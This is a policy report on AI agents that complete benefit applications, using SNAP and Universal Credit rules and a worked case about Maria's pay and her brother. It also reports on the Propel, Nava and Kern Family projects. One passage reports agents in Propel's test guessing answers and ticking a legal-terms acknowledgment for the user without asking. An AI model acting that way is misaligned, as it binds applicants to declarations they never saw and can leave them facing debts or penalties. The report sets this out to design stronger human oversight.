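# Keeping people in control of their benefit cases when an AI agent acts for them

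## What a benefit case is, and what an AI agent can do in it

A benefit case is the record of dealings between a public agency and a person who claims or receives help such as cash, food assistance or health cover. It opens when the person applies and stays open as long as the benefit lasts, because the agency keeps checking whether the person still qualifies. Until recently, applicants did the paperwork themselves or got help from someone such as a relative or charity adviser. Now an AI agent can do much of this paperwork. An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out steps on websites or in other systems for a person. The applicant still vouches for the answers and usually has to repay any overpayment. The practical problem is how applicants can keep control of a case that software partly runs.

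In the United States, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) puts money for food on a payment card each month. The federal Food and Nutrition Administration (formerly the Food and Nutrition Service) oversees the program, and state agencies decide cases. Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. A single national department, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), runs it, mostly through an online account.

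### From application to appeal

Under federal regulations as of August 2026, a household can apply for SNAP by filing a form with only a name, an address and a signature (eCFR, *Certification of Eligible Households*). The regulations also require every state to offer a way to do this immediately. Those three items aren't enough to show whether the household qualifies, but submitting them sets the filing date. The agency has 30 calendar days from that date to get benefits to an eligible household that completes the process. The first month's benefit covers only the days from the filing date to the end of the month, so in a 30-day month, a family that files on the 11th instead of the 1st loses a third of that month's benefit.

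States explain the rule to applicants in their own words. Nebraska DHHS, the state's health and human services department, dates a telephone application to the day the caller signs by voice. Montana DPHHS, the equivalent department in Montana, tells people they may submit at any point while answering the questions. An AI agent can therefore secure the date by quickly filing the minimum and then check the rest, whereas waiting to complete the form loses the household benefit for each day it takes. Universal Credit has no such three-item claim. A claim normally dates from the day the claimant submits the completed online form, and the first payment usually follows about five weeks later.

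Next, the state must verify every applicant household's income, and check who belongs to the household if that seems questionable. It must allow at least ten days to provide proof and help a cooperating household obtain it. An eligibility worker then interviews a household member or an authorized representative, often by telephone. The worker must explore and resolve anything unclear or incomplete, not just read the form back. The worker might catch an agent's mistake here, but might not ask about a wrong answer that looks clear and complete.

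The agency then sends its decision. To reduce or stop the benefit during the approved period, it must usually send a letter at least ten days beforehand, explaining the reason and the right to a hearing.

While receiving benefits, a household must report certain changes, which vary by state. State of Connecticut's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists three for ordinary SNAP households: gross income rising above 130 percent of the federal poverty level, work hours falling below 80 a month for adults who face a work requirement, and a gambling or lottery win of $4,250 or more. Each report is due by the 10th of the following month. In Universal Credit, the monthly calculation uses the payroll returns that employers send to the tax authority, so most employees do not report their wages, but they must report other changes, such as a new partner or a move.

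SNAP approval lasts for a fixed period. Most households must reapply, with a new signature, by the 15th of the period's last month to keep their benefits without a break. They must also generally have an interview at least once every 12 months. Universal Credit has no fixed renewal date because DWP recalculates the award each month, but DWP can review a claim. A SNAP household that disputes a decision has 90 days to ask, orally or in writing, for a fair hearing before an official who took no part in the decision. A Universal Credit claimant must normally ask DWP to reconsider before going to an independent tribunal.

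### Acts that bind the applicant

Many steps in a case, such as looking up a rule, reading a letter or saving a draft, don't affect anyone's rights. A binding act is one that has legal or financial effect. On a website it can be a single click, since the eCFR lists clicking a "Submit" button as an example of an electronic signature. By signing a SNAP application, an adult in the household also certifies under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The table lists the main binding acts under the federal SNAP rules and how to reverse them, where that is possible.

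| Binding act | What it commits the applicant to | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and submitting an application or renewal | The truth of the answers. A finding of an intentional false statement bars the person from SNAP, for 12 months the first time | Correct errors at the interview, or withdraw before the decision |
| Sending a signed, written report of a change | A possible cut without the usual ten days' warning, if the report alone settles the new amount | Request a hearing in time to keep the earlier amount while it is pending |
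| Asking for a hearing while benefits continue | Repayment of the excess if the household loses | Waive the continued benefits |
| Withdrawing an application | Loss of the original filing date | The agency must contact the household to confirm; the household may reapply |
| Asking in writing to close the case | An end to benefits without advance notice | Request a hearing, or apply again |
| Withdrawing a hearing request | Dismissal of the request, so that the agency's decision stands | After an oral withdrawal, ten days from receipt of the agency's letter to reinstate it |

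An agent can also bind the applicant by leaving a box blank. If a hearing request form does not clearly waive continued benefits, the agency must assume that the household wants them, which exposes the applicant to a possible debt. In Universal Credit, the claimant must also accept a "claimant commitment", a personal list of duties that may include hours of job search, and DWP can reduce payments to a claimant who fails to meet it without good reason.

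### Maria's household

Maria has one child and earns $16 an hour. Her last four weekly pay stubs show 22, 30, 26 and 18 hours. Her brother sleeps in the apartment but buys and cooks his own food. She gives an AI agent access to her documents and asks it to apply for SNAP. The agent reads only the latest stub, which shows 18 hours. It must also decide whom to list as household members.

Pay and household membership are both eligibility-relevant fields, meaning the answers can change whether a household gets SNAP or how much it gets. Federal rules treat income from the past 30 days as an indicator of future income, unless that income has changed or will foreseeably change, and they allow a longer period where 30 days would mislead. The State of Connecticut instructs its workers to average uneven wages by adding up the gross pay, dividing by the number of pay dates and converting the result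 to a monthly figure. One pay stub is not enough for that calculation, and Maria's latest shows the fewest hours of the four. An application based on that stub alone would understate her usual earnings, and her household would normally have to repay any overpayment, even though nobody meant to mislead the agency.

The brother's status is harder to determine because no document in Maria's files settles it. The State of Connecticut treats people as living together if they usually sleep in the same home and share rooms such as a kitchen or bathroom, which probably describes him. But sharing a home isn't enough to make people one SNAP household. The federal test is whether they customarily buy food and prepare meals together. Some people count together even if they don't: spouses, parents and their children under 22 who live with them, and a child under 18 who lives under the parental control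 of another household member.

So an adult brother who shops and cooks for himself normally stands outside Maria's household, while a 16-year-old brother who depends on her would fall inside it. If the agency doubts the arrangement, the people who claim to be separate have to prove it. Mass Legal Services' *What is a SNAP household or assistance unit?*, a legal aid guide from Massachusetts, warns that these rules can confuse both applicants and advocates, since cash assistance and the state's Medicaid program look instead at who has legal responsibility for whom. An agent that carries an answer over from one program to the other could easily get it wrong. The reliable course is to ask Maria how old her brother is and how the two of them eat. (Universal Credit would leave him out of her claim, although an adult relative in the home can reduce the help she gets with rent.)

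### Four things the software may do

How much a mistake about the stub or the brother affects Maria's case depends on what she has let the software do. The least she can let it do is answer questions. Propel's *Benefits navigation and the potential of AI*, an essay from a US company that makes an app for SNAP recipients, describes a tool that explained official notices in plain language. A legal aid expert tried it on a notice of a missed interview and pointed out that the notice left out one of the most valuable facts, which was that the recipient could insist on an interview in person. Poor advice can do harm, but Maria still makes every entry and decision herself.

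Software can go further by prefilling the form with proposed answers, which Maria then reviews and submits. Propel argues in *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* that this is the right role for agents, and notes that prefilled forms are already common in SNAP and Medicaid renewals. The 18-hour week would be on the form for Maria to check, but she might not notice that it was being used to represent the whole month.

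An agent may also operate the website by clicking through pages, uploading documents and, if nothing prevents it, submitting the application. For Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, staff asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to complete online applications in California and Florida for an invented applicant, but not to submit them. The test was small and informal. Both agents found the right sites and started the forms, and ChatGPT uploaded a bank statement, but neither got through an application within an hour without human intervention. Both also filled gaps with guesses and ticked a box confirming that the user had read the statement of legal terms, so the instruction not to submit did not keep the user in control of accepting those terms.

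Finally, software may later act without being asked. It might watch Maria's payroll data and report changes to the state, a possibility Propel raises as an open question. Extra reporting could hurt her. Under the simplified reporting system that states may adopt, a household must report only a few kinds of change between its scheduled reports, but some states act on any change a household volunteers. An agent that reported a run of 30-hour weeks could therefore lower Maria's benefit even though she had no duty to report them. If the report were written and signed, she might not learn of the cut until the day the smaller payment arrived.

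A single product may do all four things in the same week, so we learn little from hearing that Maria "uses an agent". We need to know which acts the agent is allowed to perform and when it must stop and wait for her.

### Control as five powers

Maria controls her case if she can find out what the agent says in her name, correct it, refuse it, end the agent's access, and reach the case without the agent.

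SNAP law already supports some of these. The state must offer Maria a copy of her completed application, which helps her know what it contains. If she signs by telephone, the state must also send her written instructions for correcting errors. She can refuse by not signing, since the state cannot approve an unsigned form, or by withdrawing before a decision. Someone without any software can still apply on paper, sign by hand and request a face-to-face interview.

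These duties fall on the agency, however, and let people see only what it received. A copy of the application would show Maria the income figure, but not that three other pay stubs went unread. To learn that, she needs a record from the agent or its vendor, the company or nonprofit that supplies the agent. The power to refuse is also much more useful before a binding act than after it.

A person's power over the agent depends heavily on who holds the account. Propel proposes that users should always be able to open their accounts directly and to revoke an agent's access at any time without losing the ability to manage their case. If the agent had registered Maria's account with an email address that only its vendor could access, she could dismiss the agent, but the agency's electronic notices would keep going to an inbox she couldn't read. A ten-day deadline could pass before she found out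 about it.

There are five main views on how to secure these powers. The first is that the agent should prepare the case and the applicant should check and sign it. The second is that a trained human helper should check the agent's work, since few applicants know the rules well enough to catch every error. The third is that whoever files the application must answer for what it contains. The fourth is that the applicant should grant limited permission for particular acts, with the agency checking and recording each one. The fifth is that the agency should do more of the work itself, so that applicants have less to delegate.

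## First view: the agent prepares, and the applicant checks and signs

On this view, an AI agent prepares the application and leaves the decisions to the applicant. Maria's agent would find the program, read her papers and draft the answers, and she would decide what goes to the state in her name. The most developed version is in a July 2026 essay by Propel, which could gain business from rules that encourage such software.

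### The case for an assister

Many people lose benefits because of paperwork alone. One in three SNAP applicants is denied for not making it through the process, without being found ineligible, according to *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a US policy institute. Propel counts 17 million people who lost Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes, through such procedural denials when states rechecked eligibility after the pandemic.

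Agents could take over much of the work without having the power to bind the applicant. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches the burdens people face in dealing with government to things an agent can do. An agent can explain complex rules in plain language, compare a person's data with the entitlement rules, and look out for benefits the person has never heard of. Maria could have all of these services and still sign for herself. A list of capabilities doesn't show, though, that people who use agents get more of the help they are due.

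Propel's own argument is mainly legal. Propel sorts people who help others with government programs into three roles. Assisters, such as SNAP outreach workers, explain programs, gather documents and prepare applications, with no legal liability of their own. Preparers, such as tax return preparers, are liable for what they submit. Representatives act fully in the applicant's place and take on the legal risk. Software cannot be liable under current US law, so Propel starts agents off as assisters. However, the software's vendor can be liable, which weakens this argument.

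A better reason for Maria to check and sign is that only she and her brother know how they eat, and any penalty or debt would fall on her. If the agent signed, she would lose her last chance to correct a mistake before it counted against her.

The assister model also requires little of the agency's technology. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that in November 2026 Marie Eichholtzer, a World Bank specialist, rated existing national ID systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action. She said that a way to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built". If Maria approves each binding act herself, the state needs to verify only that she did so.

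SNAP already allows a state worker or someone from a community organization to enter a household's answers when it applies by telephone, and the applicant then signs by voice. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP & Medicaid Telephonic Signature Toolkit* says that states must keep the signature retrievable and linked to the case, promptly send the applicant a written copy, offer a simple way to request corrections, and preserve the right to apply in writing. These rules would work just as well if an AI agent entered the answers. But a person on the telephone usually has to ask a question to get an answer, whereas an agent can take the answer from a file, or guess it, without Maria hearing the question.

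### Propel's four draft principles

Propel proposes that agents identify the cases they work on. California's BenefitsCal website has a way to mark an application as assisted by AI, and elsewhere an agent might upload a cover page explaining its role. Agencies could then check whether marked cases fail more often on paperwork. But the proposal depends on vendors' cooperation. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public service leaders, warns that an agent working inside a person's own browser may be indistinguishable from that person. Vendors and applicants would also have a reason not to disclose an agent's role if states treated marked cases worse. Propel leaves open whether states should treat them like any other assisted case.

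Propel calls its next principle "Assist, don't sign", but the wording under that title is looser. It forbids an agent to sign or tick a legal acknowledgment "unless the user also sees the complete text", so an agent could display three screens of legal text, tick the box itself and still comply. The safer reading is that Maria must see the text and tick the box herself.

Users should also keep control of their accounts and be able to end the agent's access, but many people will hand over their password. Amy Gleason, who heads the US DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, pointed out in November 2026 that an agent with a person's login can have the same access as the person, even if the person wants it to do only a few tasks (MeriTalk, *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*). If Maria shared her password, she could end the agent's access only by changing the password,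 and she would have to know to do that.

Lastly, users should be able to review anything that may affect whether they qualify or how much they get. Propel accepts that people may reasonably skip the many ancillary questions on SNAP forms. Skipping them shortens the review, but "affects eligibility" is too narrow a test for what to include. In Propel's trial, agents cut a mistyped phone number to ten digits and opted for paperless notices without asking. Neither entry changes the benefit amount, but either could make Maria miss an interview or a deadline and lose the benefit.

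Propel wants to turn these principles into a public "Benefits Navigation Agent Standard" that covers consent, safe interfaces with states' eligibility systems, and auditable interactions. Its models include the General Transit Feed Specification, the shared format transit operators use to publish timetables. It hopes to avoid a repeat of Intuit's Benefit Assist, a 2015 tax software feature that sent SNAP applications to states without any coordination with them. Propel also argues that states lack guidance. A White House framework of March 2026 directs them not to "unduly burden" the use of AI for lawful activity, but the encouragement Propel quotes from the federal food agency concerns states' own use of automation, so it offers little guidance on software that applicants use.

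The standard was still a proposal at the end of 2026. Propel described a coalition of states, navigators and technologists but named no members. Later in July, the company's list of articles, *Insights*, showed nothing newer than that month's essay. By early December there was still no sign of a published draft, a named partner or any public criticism. The lack of criticism probably means few people have looked at the idea closely. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has set up a separate group on the identity and authority of agents. Biometric Update reports that the group was to hold its first in-person meeting in Paris on November 30.

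### Deciding what Maria must check one by one

Propel's principles leave most of the design open. Maria would soon press "yes" out of habit if the agent asked her to approve each entry separately, but if it asked her to approve the whole form at once, the pay figure would be hard to spot among dozens of harmless answers.

Singapore's government ran a four-month trial of agents with Google from August 2025, which included a mock application for social assistance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) draws the lesson that higher-risk actions may need approval beforehand, while lower-risk ones can be checked afterward, provided that someone can reverse the outcome and the person has a means of redress. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, similarly advises organizations to set checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether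 human oversight still works, because people tend to trust automated output too readily.

Most fields on a benefits form can be sorted by what happens to Maria if the answer is wrong and whether a document could settle it. The table applies both tests to her case.

| Kind of entry | Examples | How Maria checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that only she can supply | How she and her brother eat; whether her hours will change | The agent asks, and she answers each question |
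| Amounts from documents | Gross pay, rent | One at a time, with the source and any arithmetic alongside |
| "None" answers | No second job, no child support | One at a time, because no document can prove them |
| Ways to reach her | Phone number, mailing address, paper or electronic notices | One at a time |
| Details copied from an identity document | Her name and date of birth | Together, on one list |
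| Questions with no effect on the case | Optional survey questions | She may skip them |

Grouping reduces the number of decisions Maria has to make, and she still sees every answer on the list. The "none" answers need more care than they usually get. An agent that has seen no paperwork for a second job can easily enter "no other income", and the form will look complete even if the job exists.

### What the review screen shows

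The screen should show the source of each answer beside it, whether that is a named document, something Maria told the agent, or the agent's own inference. The agent should not enter an inference on the form until Maria has confirmed it. The screen should also list any relevant documents the agent did not use, such as Maria's three earlier pay stubs.

If the agent doesn't know an answer, it should leave the field blank. A blank on a SNAP application does little harm at first. According to the State of Connecticut's *Application Process*, the state sends an application back only if the name, address or signature is missing, and workers get other missing information at the interview. A guess is worse, because Maria then certifies it as true and the worker may see no reason to ask about it. Some web forms require an answer before the user can continue. The agent then has to stop and ask Maria,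 even if the form would accept a plausible guess.

The screen also has to catch entries the form doesn't need. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the agent in the Singapore trial could spot missing or inconsistent facts and ask about them, but in a significant number of cases it also entered irrelevant information the testers had given it. Maria shares an apartment with her brother. If one of his pay stubs is in the folder she uploads, an agent that makes this mistake could add his wages to hers.

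For some steps, most clearly entering logins and identity numbers, the agent should stop and let Maria take over the keyboard. Agents that work in a browser commonly see the page through screenshots. Fintech News Singapore notes that these can capture identification numbers and financial details, so the software should take none while Maria types her password or Social Security number. When a fact is ambiguous, the agent only needs to ask her a question. It should ask for the fact and work out the legal category itself, since Maria can answer "Is your brother in your SNAP household?" only if she knows the rule.

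The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires SNAP forms to describe the civil and criminal penalties "in prominent and boldface lettering and understandable terms". If Maria reads only the agent's summary, she won't see the boldface text. The agent may add an explanation or a translation, but the screen should show the state's full legal wording before she can tick the box.

During Propel's trial, one agent warned that the state's website would time out after 15 minutes, which is too short to check the answers carefully against pay stubs. Maria should therefore review the answers in the agent's own workspace before the agent enters them on the state's site. This brings back a risk of misclicks, so she also needs to see what the site recorded.

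### The procedure

A review point is a point where the agent must stop until a human has checked or decided something. With these review points in place, a SNAP application proceeds as follows.

1. Maria opens the state's website and logs in herself. She types any password or identity number that the site requires, at this stage or later.
2. The agent shows her a minimal application with her name and address. She signs and files it.
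3. The agent reads every relevant document, drafts the answers and attaches a source to each. It leaves unknown answers blank.
4. It asks her about the blanks and about any conflict between documents.
5. She confirms the important answers one by one and the routine details as a group.
6. The agent enters the approved answers on the state's site, then shows her the site's own summary and marks anything that differs from what she approved.
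7. She reads the full legal text and ticks the boxes herself.
8. She presses "Submit", on a page where that is the only decision to make.
9. The agent saves a copy of the application with the sources and the state's confirmation, and tells her how to correct an error.

The vendor should build the stops into the software so that the agent cannot press "Submit". Telling the model not to press it gives much weaker protection.

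The copy in the last step follows the rules for telephone signatures. The Food and Nutrition Service, as the federal food agency was then called, told states in a memo that they need not record a whole conversation, only the applicant's spoken assent and the information she assented to. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that one state working on telephone signatures found that its system could not generate the required copy. That is a good reason for the agent to save its own. The Center also describes nonprofits in Pennsylvania that record application calls, store the recordings securely and give them to the state on request. A vendor could handle its records in a similar way.

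If Maria spots an error later, the agent can draft the correction, but she should approve it before it goes out. A correction changes what she has told the state under penalty and may change her benefit.

### Maria's pay and her brother

At $16 an hour, Maria's four stubs show gross pay of $352, $480, $416 and $288. The total is $1,536, an average of $384 a week for 24 hours' work. At 4.3 weeks to a month, her monthly gross pay is about $1,651. Using only the latest stub would give $1,238, which is $413 too low. The review screen shows all four amounts and the calculation. If the form has a box for usual weekly hours, the agent enters 24 and notes that her hours vary.

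The agent then asks Maria whether she had any other pay in those four weeks and whether she expects her hours to change, since the pay stubs don't show either. The second question matters because federal rules don't allow recent income to be used as a guide when a change is foreseeable. If her manager has told her that she will work 18 hours a week from now on, the lower figure might be the right one. But it would be based on Maria's statement about the future, and she should expect the state to ask for proof, perhaps a letter from her employer.

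The agent leaves the household question about Maria's brother blank and asks her how old he is and whether the two of them usually buy food and cook together. If she answers that he is 27 and does both for himself, the agent proposes to leave him out of her SNAP household and shows the rule next to her answers. Many forms also ask separately about everyone who lives at the address, and he should be listed there with a note that he buys and prepares his own food. If Maria answers that he is 16 and depends on her, the agent proposes to include him. In both cases, the saved copy shows that the household entry came from Maria's answers rather than from a guess.

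### Filing first and finishing later

A review like this may take Maria several days if she has to find a missing stub or talk to her brother, and her first month's benefit is counted only from the day she files. So an agent that filed everything immediately might serve her better than one that waited for her to check it.

The minimal application in step 2 removes most of this conflict. If Maria files it on the 3rd and finishes the review on the 9th, she keeps six days of benefits she would have lost by waiting. The food agency recommended the same order for telephone applications in 2024, advising states to take the name, address and spoken signature before anything else, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports. A vendor would have to design its agent to file the minimal application first, because both agents in Propel's trial followed the websites' advice and continued past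 it.

What the early signature covers matters because Maria can safely vouch for her name and address on the 3rd, but not for a pay figure that nobody has worked out yet. The Alabama Department of Human Resources accepts an application without the signed perjury statement, but the household must supply it later in the process. New York's rule on the *Application form* has a similar effect. A form with a name, address and signature counts as filed, but the local office will not determine eligibility until the applicant has completed and signed the form.

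The 2024 guidance also forbids states to require a written or electronic signature from telephone applicants who have already given a valid spoken one. This spares applicants from mailing in a second signature, but one taken at the start of the call could be treated as covering every answer that follows. An agent should therefore get Maria's explicit agreement to the finished answers, even where the state needs no second signature, and keep a record of that agreement with her copy.

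Early filing has some drawbacks. It starts a process that Maria must finish, and she may get a procedural denial if she misses the interview or never sends her proof. It can also create work for the office. According to the Missouri Family Support Division's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Manual*, staff who can't find or assign a client number can't register the application in the eligibility system, so they put it on a separate tracker while the processing deadlines keep running. Schmitz and colleagues warn that agents could bring surges of requests that strain unprepared services. Thousands of bare applications from people who never return would be one such surge, though a few questions about income before step 2 would screen out some of these applications. Universal Credit doesn't allow this kind of early filing, so a claimant in the United Kingdom still loses benefit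 for each day of review.

Maria answers the right questions under this procedure, but some answers depend on how the state interprets its rules. Her brother might buy his own groceries and still cook dinner with her three nights a week. She could report that accurately without knowing whether it counts as "customarily" preparing meals together, and the agent could misread the rule too. Someone who handles such cases every week would be more likely to know.

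## Second view: a trained helper checks the agent's work

On this view, the agent still drafts the application, but a trained helper reviews the draft before anything reaches the agency. A benefits navigator who files SNAP applications every week knows which answers matter and why, such as the one about how Maria's brother eats, while Maria has no reason to know this.

The helper's main advantage is being able to ask Maria questions. A review screen can show her only the entries the agent made and the papers it found. If she mentions that she minds a neighbor's baby on Saturdays for cash, a helper will recognize that as income and ask how much she gets, although no document records it. Helpers also keep her company during a worrying task. In *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, an article from a UK government AI team, Downs includes sharing responsibility among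 the reasons people turn to others, such as specialist charity workers. Maria may feel that she is sharing the responsibility, but she is still the one who signs and who owes any debt.

### How Nava's Form-Filling Assistant works

Nava Labs has built a tool that follows this pattern. The lab is the charitably funded division of Nava, a US company that builds digital services for government. It developed the tool with Amplifi, a technology nonprofit, and the Riverside County Children and Families Commission in California, also called First 5 Riverside. The commission supports families with children up to age five, and its caseworkers help them apply for benefits. Google contributed $1.5 million.

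A caseworker gives the agent the client's name and the web address of an application form. The agent searches the commission's case management system and other databases for answers to the form's questions, according to Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’*, an article from a US news site about state and local government. If a field is for a phone number, the agent looks for one in the client's records and enters it. It also lists the fields it could not complete.

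Under First 5 Riverside's *Data Sharing Agreement* with Nava, signed in October 2025, the tool connects to Apricot360, where the commission keeps intake data from its home visits and family resource centers. The two sides can add other commission-owned databases by written agreement, but the project doesn't extend to the county's wider systems. The agent therefore works mostly from what families have already told the commission's staff.

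Reusing that information is deliberate. Jillian Hammer, a designer and researcher at Nava, said Riverside's staff believe clients should have to tell their story only once. This spares people from repeating painful details, but pay and households change. A file from a home visit in January might show hours Maria no longer works, or contain an answer about her household that she gave for another purpose.

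Nava changed the tool after caseworkers had tried it. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* reports that the agent now scans the form first and tells the caseworker what is missing, so the client can start looking for a document right away. The agent flags the fields it filled and explains why it chose the data. It also hides the running display of its work unless the caseworker opens it, because staff found that the display distracted them from the client. That seems reasonable as long as the explanations stay easy to see, since a caseworker can judge an entry from its source without watching the agent find it. Nava's *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* draws four guidelines from the work: transparency, prompts for oversight, controls for intervening, and plain language.

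According to *Form-Filling Assistant*, Nava's web page for the tool, caseworkers review the application, fill in what is missing and submit it. Many forms also include a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that tests whether the visitor is human. Someone therefore has to be at the keyboard anyway, but solving the puzzle doesn't show that they have read the form.

### The Riverside pilot

Nava planned a four-month pilot, from February to June 2026, with 20 staff in public-facing roles. Staff used the tool on applications for real families, and Route Fifty reported that about a dozen were using it in March. Nava (2026) also ran a baseline survey and usability tests, but the public descriptions don't mention a comparison group of caseworkers without the tool.

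Nava developed the tool, and most of the published findings are staff opinions. Caseworkers in early usability tests reported significant time savings, but the published accounts don't give a figure in minutes. Anahi Avila, who works at First 5 Riverside, said at a Nava webinar that the tool left more time for conversation with clients and that changes to it had made staff more confident in using it. First 5 Riverside's *Approve Contract with Nava PBC for Form-Filling Agent Pilot* (2026) cites a "strong staff-reported preference". The document is a March request to the commission for up to $175,000 to keep the pilot running until October 31 and complete a structured evaluation.

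Nava (2026) scheduled an online presentation of the pilot's findings for August 27. The announcement gives no figures for time saved, accuracy, corrections or submitted applications, and Nava's list of articles in late November included no written report of the results. The pilot is decent evidence that caseworkers can use such a tool with real families and that some of them like it. We still don't know whether their checks catch the agent's errors. A figure for time saved wouldn't answer that, because caseworkers also finish sooner if they stop reading the entries.

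Nava should be able to get the missing numbers fairly easily. The data agreement provides for an audit log of everything the agent does during the pilot, so Nava could compare the agent's entries with the ones caseworkers submitted and count the corrections. To find errors that caseworkers missed, a second person would have to rebuild a sample of applications from the original documents. Asking the families what they thought they had agreed to would also be worthwhile.

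Nava has published an evaluation of another of its tools, a chatbot that explains program rules to caseworkers. Good results with the chatbot wouldn't carry over to form-filling. Caseworkers who ask a question are already thinking about it, but they can easily miss a wrong entry when they review a completed form.

### Other ways to divide the work

Kern Family Health Care, a health plan in Bakersfield, California, uses an AI caller, "Angelica", to phone members who are due to renew Medi-Cal, the state's version of Medicaid, but leaves the form to people. Angelica books appointments with the plan's staff, who make sure the paperwork is right and deliver it to the county for a decision. A mistake by the AI caller is usually less serious than a mistake on the form, because staff can move a wrongly booked appointment, while a wrong income figure becomes part of what the member has signed.

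KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* reports more than 800,000 calls to the plan's 387,000 members since late 2025. Kern Family has spent about $370,000 on the software, which comes from a startup called Careforce. That is about 46 cents a call, not counting the staff who handle the appointments. Kern Family estimates that using staff instead would have cost $2.4 million. The plan's renewal rate in April was 94.9 percent. It is hard to say how much of that is due to Angelica without a comparison group, especially since the county has also stationed workers in the plan's building to answer questions.

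Kern Family has a financial interest in these renewals because Medi-Cal pays it to cover its members. Members usually want to keep their coverage too. But a plan that loses money when someone leaves has less reason to dwell on a fact that might end that person's coverage. Mark Duggan, a Stanford economist, described a different fear, that insurers could use such software to cherry-pick patients. California bars these plans from soliciting new enrollees and leaves eligibility decisions to county officials. Neither rule would stop a program from calling healthier members more often.

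Vanessa Barahona, a member the plan introduced to KFF Health News, found the process easy. Angelica spoke Spanish with her and moved her appointment when it clashed with her cleaning job. Barahona said it felt like talking to a real person, and it took her a minute to realize she wasn't. The confusion probably did no harm on a reminder call. It would matter more if the caller were asking about her income, because someone who agrees to let an employee handle her details hasn't agreed to let an AI agent do it. An AI caller should identify itself before it asks for anything.

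At Citizens Advice, a UK charity, an AI tool called Caddy drafts answers for advisers, and a supervisor in the advice office approves them. This lets a new adviser draw on a more experienced colleague's judgment. But the supervisor is checking an answer to the question the adviser asked. If the adviser had never found out that Maria's brother was 16, a correct answer about adult brothers could pass the check and still be wrong for her.

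### The helper's approval and Maria's

In Nava's design, the caseworker submits the form, and the submission binds the client. Caseworkers who approve a form are judging that its entries fit the documents and the program's rules, so they can be right about every rule and still file something Maria didn't want to file. Her own approval would mean that she vouches for the facts and agrees that the agency should have them.

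| Decision | What the helper can do | What Maria has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the agent search her records | Explain which databases it will read | Agree beforehand |
| Monthly pay | Check the average and the arithmetic | Confirm that the stubs cover all her pay, and say whether her hours will change |
| Her brother's place in the household | Explain which facts matter | Supply the facts |
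| Filing today or next week | Explain what each day of waiting costs | Choose |
| Signing | Read the legal text with her | Sign, unless she has appointed an authorized representative |

The Riverside data agreement requires consent before anyone records a client's conversation. It has no similar clause on letting an agent read a client's file or complete a form in the client's name. First 5 Riverside may well cover this in its own paperwork. But the caseworker needs only a name and a web address to start the tool, so nothing in the published workflow requires the caseworker to ask the client first.

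Maria may also be unable to see what the helper is approving. A desk monitor usually faces the worker, and in a telephone appointment she can't see the screen. Nava's team looked at office layouts when it visited Riverside, which was useful because turning a monitor toward the client may do more for consent than adding more legal text.

Supporters of this view can reply that the helper and Maria should review the form together. With a second screen or a tablet, the helper could read the important entries aloud while Maria corrects them, then hand her the keyboard for the legal boxes and the "Submit" button. By telephone, the helper could read the answers back before Maria signs by voice, then send her a copy. This would take some of the time the agent had saved, but it would give Maria a real chance to object.

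Whether helpers have those minutes depends on their caseloads. Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications*, an account of a panel with the project's partners, describes social workers who have too many cases to fill out forms thoroughly. An agent can take over the typing, but they would then have to check its work under the same time pressure, and trained staff can be too quick to accept a plausible suggestion. New federal rules will soon add to the workload. Most Medicaid patients will have to renew twice a year instead of once, and work requirements start nationally in 2027. Managers will be tempted to fill any time the agent saves with extra appointments.

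Kern Family constantly adjusts Angelica's settings so that the calls don't bring in more people than its full-time staff can see. An organization with a form-filling agent could similarly limit it to drafting only as many applications a day as the helpers have time to review with their clients. The queue would be longer, and some people would wait for an appointment, so it is important to file the minimal application first.

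### Maria's stubs at the helper's desk

Suppose Maria's file contains only her latest pay stub, and the agent's draft lists her monthly income as $1,238. A helper familiar with hourly work would ask her whether 18 hours was a normal week, a question she can answer without knowing any SNAP rules. If she says it was a slow week, he would ask for the other three stubs and correct the figure to about $1,651. If her hours have dropped for good, he probably knows what kind of employer's letter the local office accepts and can help her request one.

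He should then show Maria both figures, explain that the higher one may mean a smaller benefit, and let her confirm it. If he corrected the draft after she went home, she would be responsible for a number she had never seen.

A helper is especially useful if Maria and her brother share only some of their dinners. The helper can ask who pays for those dinners and what her brother eats on the other nights, and may remember how the local office treated a similar family. If the answer is still unclear, he can put the facts in a note and leave the decision to the eligibility worker. The helper shouldn't choose an answer because it brings the larger benefit.

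Even a careful helper will sometimes misjudge a case like this. If the state later decides that the brother belonged in the household, Maria may have to repay part of what she received. The Riverside data agreement would do little to shift that cost. Only First 5 Riverside and Nava can enforce it, so it gives families no rights. It also limits Nava's total liability to the lesser of $7,000 and the amount the commission paid under the agreement, and Nava did that work for free.

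## Third view: whoever files the application must answer for it

The Riverside agreement gives families no claim against the organizations that prepare their applications. Supporters of a third view would change that by putting legal duties on the intermediary, the organization that prepares and files a case for someone else. An intermediary that did careless work might have to pay damages or lose the right to file.

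An intermediary can prevent errors more easily than Maria can. If her agent reads only the latest pay stub, she sees one wrong figure. The vendor handles thousands of applications, so it can measure how often its software makes that mistake and fix it for everyone. It can also spread the cost. Suppose one application in 100 led to a $600 debt. The vendor could cover every such debt by setting aside $6 per application, while Maria would have to pay $600 herself, more than a week and a half of her gross pay. An agency can also bar a bad vendor without taking help away from anyone who qualifies.

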